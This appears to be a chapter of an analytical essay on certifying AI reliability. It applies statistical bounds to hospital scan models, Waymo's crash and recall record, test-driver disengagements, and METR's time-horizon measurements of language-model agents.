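Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialise in the assurance of critical systems, conclude that engineers should treat an AI model as an untrusted black box rather than try to establish that it is reliable. Engineers should place a guard around it, a simpler component that checks the model's behaviour while it runs and can override it. Very high confidence in a component requires an understanding of how it works as well as tests. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning, because training shapes a model's behaviour through examples and nobody can follow its inner workings in detail. If engineers can verify the guard by conventional methods, they can have strong confidence in the whole system while assuming little about the model. Engineers already do something similar with commercial software of unknown quality.

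The guard has to recognise danger, which is harder when doing so requires perception. Software can calculate whether a car has enough room to stop, but it first has to know where the other vehicles are. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that such guards are difficult to build without machine learning. They propose putting further guards around the learned ones, ending with conventional components. They also propose reducing reliance on learned perception by using diverse systems and narrowly defined operating conditions. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they add that AI-based checkers should differ from the systems they monitor and be "demonstrably more reliable".

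Showing that a guard catches enough of a model's errors can take as much testing as the guard was supposed to save. Suppose the hospital model misses an urgent finding on 1% of scans. To bring the combined miss rate down to 8.5 in a million, a guard may overlook only 0.085% of the model's misses. By the zero-failure bound, the guard would have to catch about 3,500 misses in a row. At two misses a day, that takes nearly five years, as long as it would take to test an unguarded model against the same target.

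A guard therefore saves testing mainly when engineers can establish its reliability another way, such as by analysing a design simple enough to understand completely. A learned guard doesn't have this advantage. It can still prevent many failures, and the hospital might test it faster on misses collected from other hospitals. But if it overlooked half of the findings the model misses, the combined miss rate would still be 0.5%.

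Bloomfield and Rushby's argument is strongest where simple measurements reveal the danger, as in a nuclear plant, or where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Conventional software can check whether an AI system's proposed delivery schedule is feasible, but not whether a scan shows a brain bleed. At the hospital, a conventional guard could enforce the certificate's measurable limits, but it would not lower the model's miss rate within them.

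Even a perfectly built guard enforces only the limits that somebody wrote down. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to the requirements themselves, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where engineers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor.

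### After an alarm

An alarm doesn't always mean the model has to change. With a 5% false-alarm rate for each monthly certificate, a hospital where nothing changes has up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If an investigation finds no cause, the model and its conditions are still the ones the hospital tested. The same is nearly true if the cause was a fault in the data pipeline, although the hospital has to test the repair. Leest and colleagues' method estimates how much performance such a repair would restore.

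Retraining, by contrast, produces a new system. The old record counts as evidence for it only as far as the assessor can defend a belief about how the two versions compare. The scans used for retraining can't serve as an independent test, so the hospital has to collect new ones while radiologists work without the model. This could again take ten days for the looser definition of failure and nearly five years for the strict one. The hospital also has to compute a new baseline for the error test, since the old upper bound on the error rate applied to the old version.

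Some systems retrain themselves without waiting for an alarm. Schirmer and colleagues study models that adjust to each batch of unlabelled inputs. This can keep accuracy high for a time, but it can also make a model collapse to almost no correct answers without any visible sign. Their monitor compares the average error of all successive versions with that of the original model. It can show when to take such a model out of use, but each version operates for only one batch, so none builds up its own test record.

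## Driverless cars as a test case

Driverless cars have a public record long enough to try these methods on real data. Their operators have to report crashes to the US government, and police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities. Conditions also change while the record accumulates, because the cars get new software and drive in new places and weather.

### How far a fleet has to drive

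In 2016 Kalra and Paddock calculated for RAND, an American research institute, how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. US roads had 32,719 deaths in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, 275 million miles without a death would show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a mailing-list post, quotes their estimate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use a statistical approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes.

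Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the shorter distance. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so cars no safer than people would have had a 5% chance of no deaths. Waymo considers the mileage too small for a separate comparison of deaths, but it publishes comparisons for less severe, more common crashes.

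| Outcome | Crashes expected with human drivers | Waymo crashes | Reduction, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 85% to 99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals don't include uncertainty in the human rate. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault. For the human rate, it uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most.

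Waymo does this analysis itself, although it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and releases the data for others to check. Its choices in the analysis could hardly explain differences this large. For example, Waymo adjusts the injury-crash rate for human drivers upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than that of human drivers.

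The comparison is therefore conclusive for all three outcomes on these streets in these years, but not for deaths. It also doesn't show how the cars compare with sober, attentive drivers, because the human average includes drunk and distracted ones. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### Why a large fleet can't promise a year without a death

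The hospital's strict certificate guarantees a month without a miss, but a similar guarantee of no deaths makes little sense for a large fleet. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year at the human death rate would average 1.09 deaths a year, and its chance of a year without a death is exp(−1.09), or about one in three. The table shows how that chance depends on the distance driven. These calculations treat deaths as independent events.

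| Death rate | 100 million miles a year | 200 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 34% | 11% | practically 0 |
| 80% lower | 80% | 65% | 11% |
| 95% lower | 95% | 90% | 58% |

If reliability means going a set time without a death, a car five times safer than a human driver looks reliable in a small fleet and unreliable in a large one, because the large fleet drives more miles. By the same standard, human drivers fail about 90 times a day in the United States alone. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year would need a death rate 21 times lower than that of human drivers to have a 95% chance of a year without a death. Proving that rate would take the fleet 58 years of driving without a death.

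A limit on the rate is more useful because it doesn't tighten as the fleet grows. With three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound is 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate. Waymo's figures for March 2026 total 220.6 million miles, so the fleet drove about 51 million miles in the following three months. That is a pace of roughly 200 million miles a year. An interval certificate for the next year could read as follows.

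> With 95% confidence, there is at least a 0.95 probability that the fleet will have no more than ten crashes causing serious injury or death in its next 200 million miles.

Human drivers would have about 43 such crashes over that distance. At the rate seen so far, the fleet would have only an 11% chance of a year without any. The evidence therefore supports a strong claim that the fleet will have no more than ten such crashes in a year, but no useful claim that it will have none.

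The same approach will eventually work for deaths. If the record contained one death, Waymo would need 435 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the national figure of 1.09 per 100 million miles. It would pass that distance in about ten months at its current pace. With two deaths, it would need 578 million miles, which would take about a year and a half. A fair comparison would also need a death rate for city streets, since the national figure includes freeways and country roads.

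### Takeovers by test drivers

Before cars drove without anyone at the wheel, researchers studied disengagements, which were frequent enough to analyse. In a disengagement, the driver takes over or the system hands back control. California requires companies that test with a driver on board to report every one. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, modelled the reports of four companies from December 2017 to November 2019.

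They write the rate of disengagements for car i on day t as

λ_i(t) = λ_0(t) · x_i(t),

where x_i(t) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ_0(t) is the company's rate per thousand miles. If the technology improves, λ_0(t) falls. They fitted three standard curves from software reliability growth models (Musa-Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull) and a flexible curve that can follow almost any pattern. The flexible curve fitted best for every company except Zoox.

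Pan and colleagues later analysed the same data more simply, by totalling each company's monthly disengagements and fitting a constant percentage change.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Best standard curve | Monthly change in the later analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,710,000 | 224 | 0.083 | Gompertz | −2.1%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Cruise | 1,279,000 | 154 | 0.120 | Gompertz | −7.0% |
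| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 | Weibull | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 | Musa-Okumoto | +0.8%, not distinguishable from zero |

Hong and colleagues conclude that Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI improved, while Zoox stayed at about 0.6 disengagements per thousand miles. On their curves, Waymo and Cruise end the period at about 0.05 and Pony AI at about 0.1. Pony AI appears to have improved the most, from a starting rate of about 10, but all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little.

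The evidence that Waymo improved is weaker. Its monthly counts varied about twice as much as the simple model allows, and after Pan and colleagues adjusted for this, the data were consistent with anything from a 5% monthly fall to a 1% monthly rise. Two standard curves fit almost equally well but disagree about the early trend. With Hong and colleagues' estimates, the Gompertz curve shows Waymo's rate rising for about eight months before it fell, while the Musa-Okumoto curve can only fall. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo's results justified further monitoring but not a claim of progress.

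Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that even a clear downward trend in disengagements should not support a safety claim, although they had used growth models to forecast Waymo's disengagements and considered the forecasts useful for planning road tests. A disengagement depends on the test driver as well as the car. A nervous driver takes over when there is no danger, and an inattentive one misses a danger that passes without harm. As the car improves, drivers may trust it more and watch it less, so the number of takeovers can fall faster than the number of dangerous situations. A company that regulators judge by its disengagements also has a reason to reduce takeovers without reducing danger.

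A rate of 0.05 disengagements per thousand miles is about 4,600 times the rate of deaths per mile with human drivers. To estimate a death rate from disengagements, an assessor would have to know what share of them would have killed somebody if the driver had not acted, and that share can change with every software release.

Zhao and colleagues also point out that an update, like any bug fix, can make the system worse, and a growth model will not reflect this until failures occur.

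### What the mileage covers

Waymo's record comes from five metropolitan areas, and a city joins the comparison only after the cars have driven enough miles there that it is no longer a new setting. Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of both the comparisons and the overall total because the cars had driven too few miles there. By June 2026 the cars had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash, a published reduction of 100%. But human drivers would have had only about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than people would have had a 15% chance of having none. At the pace of spring 2026, the cars would need about five more months in Atlanta without a serious crash to show an improvement on human drivers with 95% confidence.

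An assessor could shorten this wait by using the record from other cities, as in the winter-to-summer example. Zhao and colleagues work out how much that saves for a claim that the death rate is no higher than the human one. Their assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, so 69 million miles without a death in the first city give her 95% confidence. The distance she then needs in a second city depends on how sure she is that the car is no worse there:

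- If she is certain, she needs no more miles.
- If she is 99% sure, she needs about 19 million.
- If she is 80% sure, she needs about 170 million.

The last figure is more than twice what the first city required. Her strong belief about the car's safety applied only to the first city, so for the second she can rely only on how the two cities compare. Zhao and colleagues apply the same calculation to a new software version, so an assessor who is 80% sure that an update did no harm would need the same 170 million miles.

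Waymo pools the miles from all its software and hardware releases. It says that splitting the record would leave too few miles in each part, and it relies on a separate approval process before each release. The pooled figures respond slowly to changes in crash rates. If the rate of injury crashes had doubled between March and June 2026, the overall reduction would have fallen only from about 82% to 79%. The reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% in an earlier update, at 170 million miles, to 95% in June, but this doesn't prove that every release in between was safe.

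The fleet is now large enough to test some releases separately. At 200 million miles a year, about 25 days without a serious crash would show with 95% confidence that a release causes fewer such crashes than human drivers do. The same test for deaths would take 16 months. A release that the whole fleet used for only a month could therefore provide useful evidence about serious injuries but almost none about deaths.

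The comparison also covers only surface streets, because Waymo has too few freeway miles. Its five areas get little or no snow. Quartz (2026) cites outside analysts who say the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Time of day affects human crash rates too, but Waymo can't adjust for it because the public mileage data are annual averages.

### School buses, floods and closed freeways

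The fleet's recalls show failures that hardly affect these totals. When a US manufacturer finds a safety defect, it reports a recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and for a driverless fleet the remedy is usually a software update.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights went off. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The recall document, as quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, traces the fault to a feature that keeps the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could treat the car as blocking the bus and needing to move.

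The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars from the start of classes in August 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. Waymo said that updates in mid-November had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. The district recorded another violation on 1 December, according to CBT News. NHTSA opened another inquiry in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

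Waymo knew of no injuries from these incidents, so they do not appear among the injury crashes. A certificate would have remained true throughout if it defined failure as a crash, but would have been violated repeatedly if it defined failure as passing a stopped school bus. The timing of a test also matters, because a test during the summer holidays would include few school buses. The continued violations also support Zhao and colleagues' warning about relying on updates.

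Other recalls followed changes in weather and road type. In April 2026, floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, swept away an empty Waymo car, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). San Antonio is not one of the five areas in the published comparison. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that on faster roads, the cars could detect standing water and slow down but still drive into it. Waymo responded the same day by tightening its weather restrictions and changing its maps, which narrowed the conditions in which the cars may operate.

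The restriction did not last on freeways. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 cases in which cars entered closed construction zones, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Waymo stopped freeway driving while it worked on a fix. In November 2026 California barred the company's cars from freeways after more incidents in construction zones. Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide. The Straits Times reports that the company also issued another recall over closed lanes before it had a remedy.

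### The next city and the next year

Waymo's crash rate varies less between cities than the human rate. It ranges from 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's percentage reduction relative to human drivers therefore varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. An assessor forecasting for another city should start from Waymo's crash rate rather than its percentage reduction.

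If the next city were exchangeable with the five already measured, it would have a one in six chance of having the highest Waymo rate of the six. But Waymo chooses where to expand, and a city with snowy winters would differ from all five in a way we can't quantify from the record.

For the next year, a claim about the fleet's average is more likely to hold than one about its performance in any one place. Suppose 10% of the next 200 million miles are in new conditions where the cars have serious crashes as often as human drivers do, and the crash rate on the other miles stays the same. The expected number of serious crashes rises from 2.2 to 6.3. The chance of more than ten is then slightly above 5%, just enough to make the certificate false. The fleet would still have 85% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Its overall rate would match theirs only if the cars had serious crashes nearly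 ten times as often as human drivers in the new conditions.

People in the new city would not benefit from that reduction, because serious crashes there would be as common as with human drivers. To protect them, a regulator would need a separate limit for that city, supported by evidence from its own roads.

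## Language models and agents

A driverless car does one job, on roads its operator chooses. A chatbot receives whatever its users type, and an agent can spend hours acting on a single request. Anyone certifying a chatbot or agent for 30 days first has to decide what counts as a demand, a failure and a condition.

A demand on a chatbot could be one message or a whole conversation. Messages are easier to count, but they aren't independent, because what a user types next depends on the last answer. For an agent, the natural demand is a task, such as fixing a bug. Tasks vary so much in length that 100 of them could take a person an afternoon or a year. A reliability claim covering 30 days therefore has to include the number of tasks and their lengths.

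Failure is harder to define when a request has many acceptable answers. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of a model that changes a "possible drug reaction" to a "drug allergy" when summarising a patient's record. The summary reads well and is mostly accurate, but it could mislead the next doctor. The paper also cites a 2025 evaluation by Williams and colleagues of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, which found invented content in 42% of the summaries and clinically relevant omissions in 47%, although the average potential harm was low. The failure rate would be 42% if any invented content counted as a failure, but could be much lower if only serious harm did.

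The conditions stated in a certificate have to include the model's users, because testing the model alone can miss failures that occur when people use it. Bean and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Mukundan and colleagues describe, gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people. Those who used a language model identified the relevant illnesses less accurately than those who used their usual sources, although the models had done well when tested alone.

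### Whether open-ended use has an operational profile

Every calculation of p so far has assumed an operational profile. Mukundan and colleagues argue that nobody has good grounds for assuming one for open-ended conversation. Writing down a probability distribution over all possible inputs gives no reason to believe that future conversations will follow it. A log of past conversations isn't enough either, because what people type depends on their own choices, the model's replies, the interface and the work they are doing. If an institution can't justify the assumptions that connect its test data to future use, it can't present a benchmark average as a guarantee.

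Draelos and colleagues (2026) put 222 patient questions to four chatbots, and doctors classed between 5% and 13% of the answers as unsafe, depending on the chatbot. As Mukundan and colleagues point out, the study doesn't estimate how often unsafe answers occur in routine use. That would require knowing how often patients ask questions like these.

Certification is also harder for a chatbot than for the hospital's scan model because a chatbot influences its inputs as well as its errors, while the scan model has no influence on which patients arrive. If a new version of a chatbot asks follow-up questions and the old one didn't, the new version will receive longer and more detailed messages, so the input profile in the old version's logs won't match the new version's.

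In principle, the argument applies to scans too, since past scans can't prove that next month's patients will resemble last month's. But the hospital has reasons to expect most of its patient mix to change slowly, such as the size and age of the local population. Nobody has a comparable basis for predicting what millions of people will ask a general chatbot.

Mukundan and colleagues accept that a bounded workflow may have a defensible distribution. Suppose the hospital uses a language model to write a two-sentence summary of each of its 200 daily scan reports. The input always has the same form, and the summaries don't affect which patient comes next. The hospital could draw 2,000 reports at random from its archive and have clinicians check the model's summaries. If they found 20 bad ones, the hospital could conclude with 95% confidence, as with the scans, that the failure probability is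 below about 1.45%. If staff could also ask the model anything they liked about a patient, the test would not support any figure for its answers to those questions.

The limits have to cover the task and also, according to Mukundan and colleagues, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions. Where no distribution can be justified, they recommend testing plausible scenarios and making narrower claims. The hospital could then certify that the model handled a named set of difficult questions correctly, but not how often it will fail in March.

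### A half-life for agents

Agents have the most developed reliability measurements of any language-model system, largely because of METR, a research organisation in Berkeley. METR gives agents software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to that time. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

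Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human minutes, its chance of completing a task of length t is

R(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. This is the exponential formula that Butler and Finelli used for software, with human working time in place of running time. It would arise if a task consisted of many small steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole, which would also mean that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

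Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The longest task an agent can complete with probability q is h · ln(q)/ln(0.5), where h is its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. That gives 0.32h for 80%, 0.15h for 90%, 0.0145h for 99% and about h/700 for 99.9%. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about four minutes.

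The model also predicts that an agent's time horizon must double about six times before the agent can do at 99% reliability what it now does at 50%. That would take about three and a half years at the seven-month doubling time in METR's first paper, or about two years at the four-month doubling time reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

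Results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to refute the half-life model. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes, for which that model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR's estimate of the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, which The Decoder described as about the same as for older models.

METR has since revised both figures. METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In March 2026 it also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals.

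| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted from half-life | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, first estimate | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, revised | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4 h) | 95 min | 49 min (21–105 min) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6 h) | 114 min | 66 min (32–132 min) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6 h) | 232 min | 70 min (27–170 min) |

The revised figures for Opus 4.5 are compatible with the half-life model, since its prediction of 95 minutes lies inside METR's interval. But the model overestimates the 80% horizon for all three agents, as it did for earlier ones. Such consistent overestimates are unlikely to be noise. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, while the half-life model implies a factor of 3.1.

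### Why agents fail more often on short tasks

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after seeing an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, R(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), to METR's data, where s sets the time scale. When k is 1, the curve is Ord's half-life model, and when k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, with most values near 0.6. With k = 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 49.

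Ord took this to mean that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. The same curve could arise if tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, as he had noted in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The failure rate within each task is constant. Across all tasks, the 50% horizon is about 3.2 hours and the 80% horizon about 0.68 hours, a ratio of 0.21 instead of the 0.32 expected if every task had the same constant failure rate. The ratio is lower because hard tasks account for most failures among short tasks but few successes among long ones.

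Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this ambiguity is general for the log-logistic curve that METR fits,

R(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

If β is at most 1, or equivalently, the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates could have produced the curve. Every agent in the table meets this condition. A failure rate that rises within each task could also have produced the curve, so more data of this kind would not settle which explanation is right.

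The average curve gives the chance of success on new tasks drawn from the same mix, so a certificate that covers only such tasks doesn't depend on the cause. The shape of the curve matters a great deal, however, to anyone who needs more than 80% reliability. For Opus 4.5, the 99% horizon is 4.3 minutes under the half-life model, 46 seconds on a log-logistic curve through METR's two revised figures, and 22 seconds on a Weibull curve through the same two points. The log-logistic and Weibull horizons differ much more in Hamilton's own fits. According to Ord, the Weibull 99% horizon is one-twentieth of the log-logistic one, and the data don't show which is right.

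METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. According to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If design mistakes made 1% of the tasks in a suite impossible, no agent could score more than 99%.

Very short tasks may also not be much easier for AI systems than half-hour ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human takes. They found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Splitting half-hour tasks into five-minute ones to reach a 99% success rate might therefore improve the success rate on each task very little.

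The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that including failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double changes by less than 10% in every variation. For the longest horizons, the lack of hard tasks is a bigger problem. METR's David Rein calls the measurement "extremely noisy", as quoted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

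### From task length to a month of use

METR's horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to do it, so a horizon of five hours doesn't mean that an agent can run for five hours without failing. METR says that agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. A month of use doesn't count as one long task either, because METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

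To certify an interval using horizons, an assessor has to multiply the chances of success for all the tasks in it. Suppose an agent with Opus 4.5's horizons does ten unrelated one-hour tasks a day. Under the half-life model, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at each task and a 24% chance of completing a day without failure. On the log-logistic curve, the figures are 77% and 8%. The agent's chance of completing a single ten-hour task on that curve is 37%, much higher than its chance of completing all ten one-hour tasks. Under the half-life model, the two chances are equal because they depend only on the total length of the tasks.

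A 30-day certificate that allows no failures is not achievable at these success rates. Even if every task were short enough for 99% success, an agent doing ten tasks a day would have only a 5% chance of completing the month without a failure. Certificates for agents therefore need either a looser definition of failure, such as a limit on the share of failed tasks, or a person who checks each result before it takes effect.

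METR's figures also apply only to tasks like the ones it tested, which are self-contained and which software can usually score. Real work often depends on earlier conversations and other people. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, Newsroom America reports, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the update's title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

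In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology commentator Ramez Naam uses company data to argue that agents doing real work inside OpenAI and Google manage far shorter tasks at 80% success than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. Companies choose which tasks to give agents, so the tasks aren't a random sample and this doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. The difference is still a reason for a company to measure reliability on its own work before it certifies anything.

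### Running the same task again

An agent that succeeds at a task today may fail at the same task tomorrow. Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability, along with robustness when conditions change, predictability (whether the system can recognise that it is likely to fail) and safety (how severe its failures are). They argue that more capable models aren't automatically more reliable. METR's estimates are consistent with this, though their margins of error are wide. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose by a factor of 2.4 and the 80% horizon by a factor of only 1.4.

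METR's repeated runs show that much of the variation in success is between tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, this would have been true of about 60% of the sets.

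A company with a fixed list of recurring tasks can use this agreement to give the agent only the tasks it does well. But a few runs per task aren't enough to identify those tasks. METR launches six runs per task, and even if all six succeed, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below 39%.

For a company whose tasks are always new, repeated runs of the same test task provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs, because their results tend to agree. If GPT-5 averages 50% success on the third of tasks where its results are mixed, then six runs on each of 228 tasks (1,368 runs) provide about as much information as 316 independent runs. Adding different tasks would improve the estimate much more than repeating the same ones.

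Merlet Echavarría measured the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. In figures that Zhao quotes, this length was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the length at which the agent has an even chance of succeeding once. If the failure rate were constant within every task, it would be four times shorter, because the chance of succeeding four times at a task of length t and half-life h would be 2^(−4t/h), the same as the chance of succeeding once at a task four times as long. This holds even when half-lives differ between tasks. If the failure rate fell within tasks, as Ord concluded, the length would be more than four times shorter.

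Zhao makes the same comparison with pairs of runs. The main analyses provide no clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls, and for the five leading models in METR's older data the rate appears to rise, or at least not to fall. In the newer data the result disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that people had actually completed under timed conditions. The result also depends on assumptions that Zhao could not verify, including that runs launched at different times fail independently. AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, which Zhao reports having checked. The evidence is therefore enough to doubt Ord's explanation but not to replace it. Researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths to find out whether agents' mistakes accumulate.

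### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some failures are too serious to tolerate even once in a million requests, and ordinary testing can't rule them out. After 10,000 test requests without a failure, the zero-failure bound still allows 300 failures in the next million.

Jones and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), try to forecast such failures from a much smaller test. They use each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. This chance can be above zero even if the behaviour never appears in the test, because a model picks its words at random from probabilities it calculates. Jones and colleagues fit an extreme-value distribution, which describes the largest values in a sample, to the probabilities of the riskiest requests and extrapolate to the riskiest request among many more.

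Suppose the riskiest of 100 test requests has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. With a hundredfold increase in requests, the number of zeros in the odds has halved, from eight to four. If it halves again with the next hundredfold increase, the riskiest of a million requests has a 1 in 100 chance. The chance that at least one of those million requests produces the behaviour is then at least 1%, and probably higher, because the other requests add to it.

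The forecast depends on a pattern that nobody has checked at the larger scale. If the riskiest of the 10,000 requests had a chance of 1 in 30,000 instead, the forecast would fall to about 1 in 320. Jones and colleagues leave to future work both uncertainty estimates and tests of whether each distribution fits and whether the test set represents the riskiest requests. Without uncertainty estimates, an assessor can't attach a confidence level to the forecast, so the forecast alone can't support an interval certificate. An assessor can still use it to show that a system with no failures in testing is too dangerous to release.

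The method also assumes that the test requests resemble future ones. Jones and colleagues hope that past requests will often be representative, and suggest that developers could collect them in a small trial. They also propose updating the forecast during use by tracking the highest elicitation probability so far. This would make the forecast less vulnerable to distribution shift and could give a warning before the first failure, which the hospital's error test can't do.

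### Models that change under the same name

Many companies use a language model that runs on its provider's computers, and the provider can change it. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June versions. A provider can keep a version unchanged under a dated name, but the answers also depend on the software that runs the model. Before METR tests a model with publicly available weights, it has to find a provider that runs the model stably and correctly.

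Frequent replacement limits the evidence available for any version. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about three months after Opus 4.5. If the hospital used each new version for 90 days, at 200 reports a day, it would collect 18,000 summaries per version. Even with no failures, those summaries would support an R(30 days) of only 0.37 with 95% confidence, and by then the version would be about to be replaced. A provider could collect millions of requests in the same period, but its customers' requests wouldn't match the hospital's profile.

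The hospital can at least detect an unannounced change to the model faster than a change in its patients, because it can test the model on cases with known answers. If an update raised the failure probability from 1% to 5%, a betting test would need about 73 cases to detect the change. With 50 cases a day, drawn at random from a large collection, the test would raise an alarm on the second day. The test would miss a change that affects only the kinds of case missing from the collection.

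### Users who adapt and attackers who search

People tend to give a system harder work once they find that it works. Suppose staff who have been giving an agent half-hour tasks start giving it one-hour tasks. On the log-logistic curve for Opus 4.5, the failure probability rises from about 15% to 23%, although neither the agent nor the staff have changed. Because success leads to harder tasks, a good record in the first weeks could be a reason to expect worse results later. A certificate can prevent this shift only by limiting the length or type of task.

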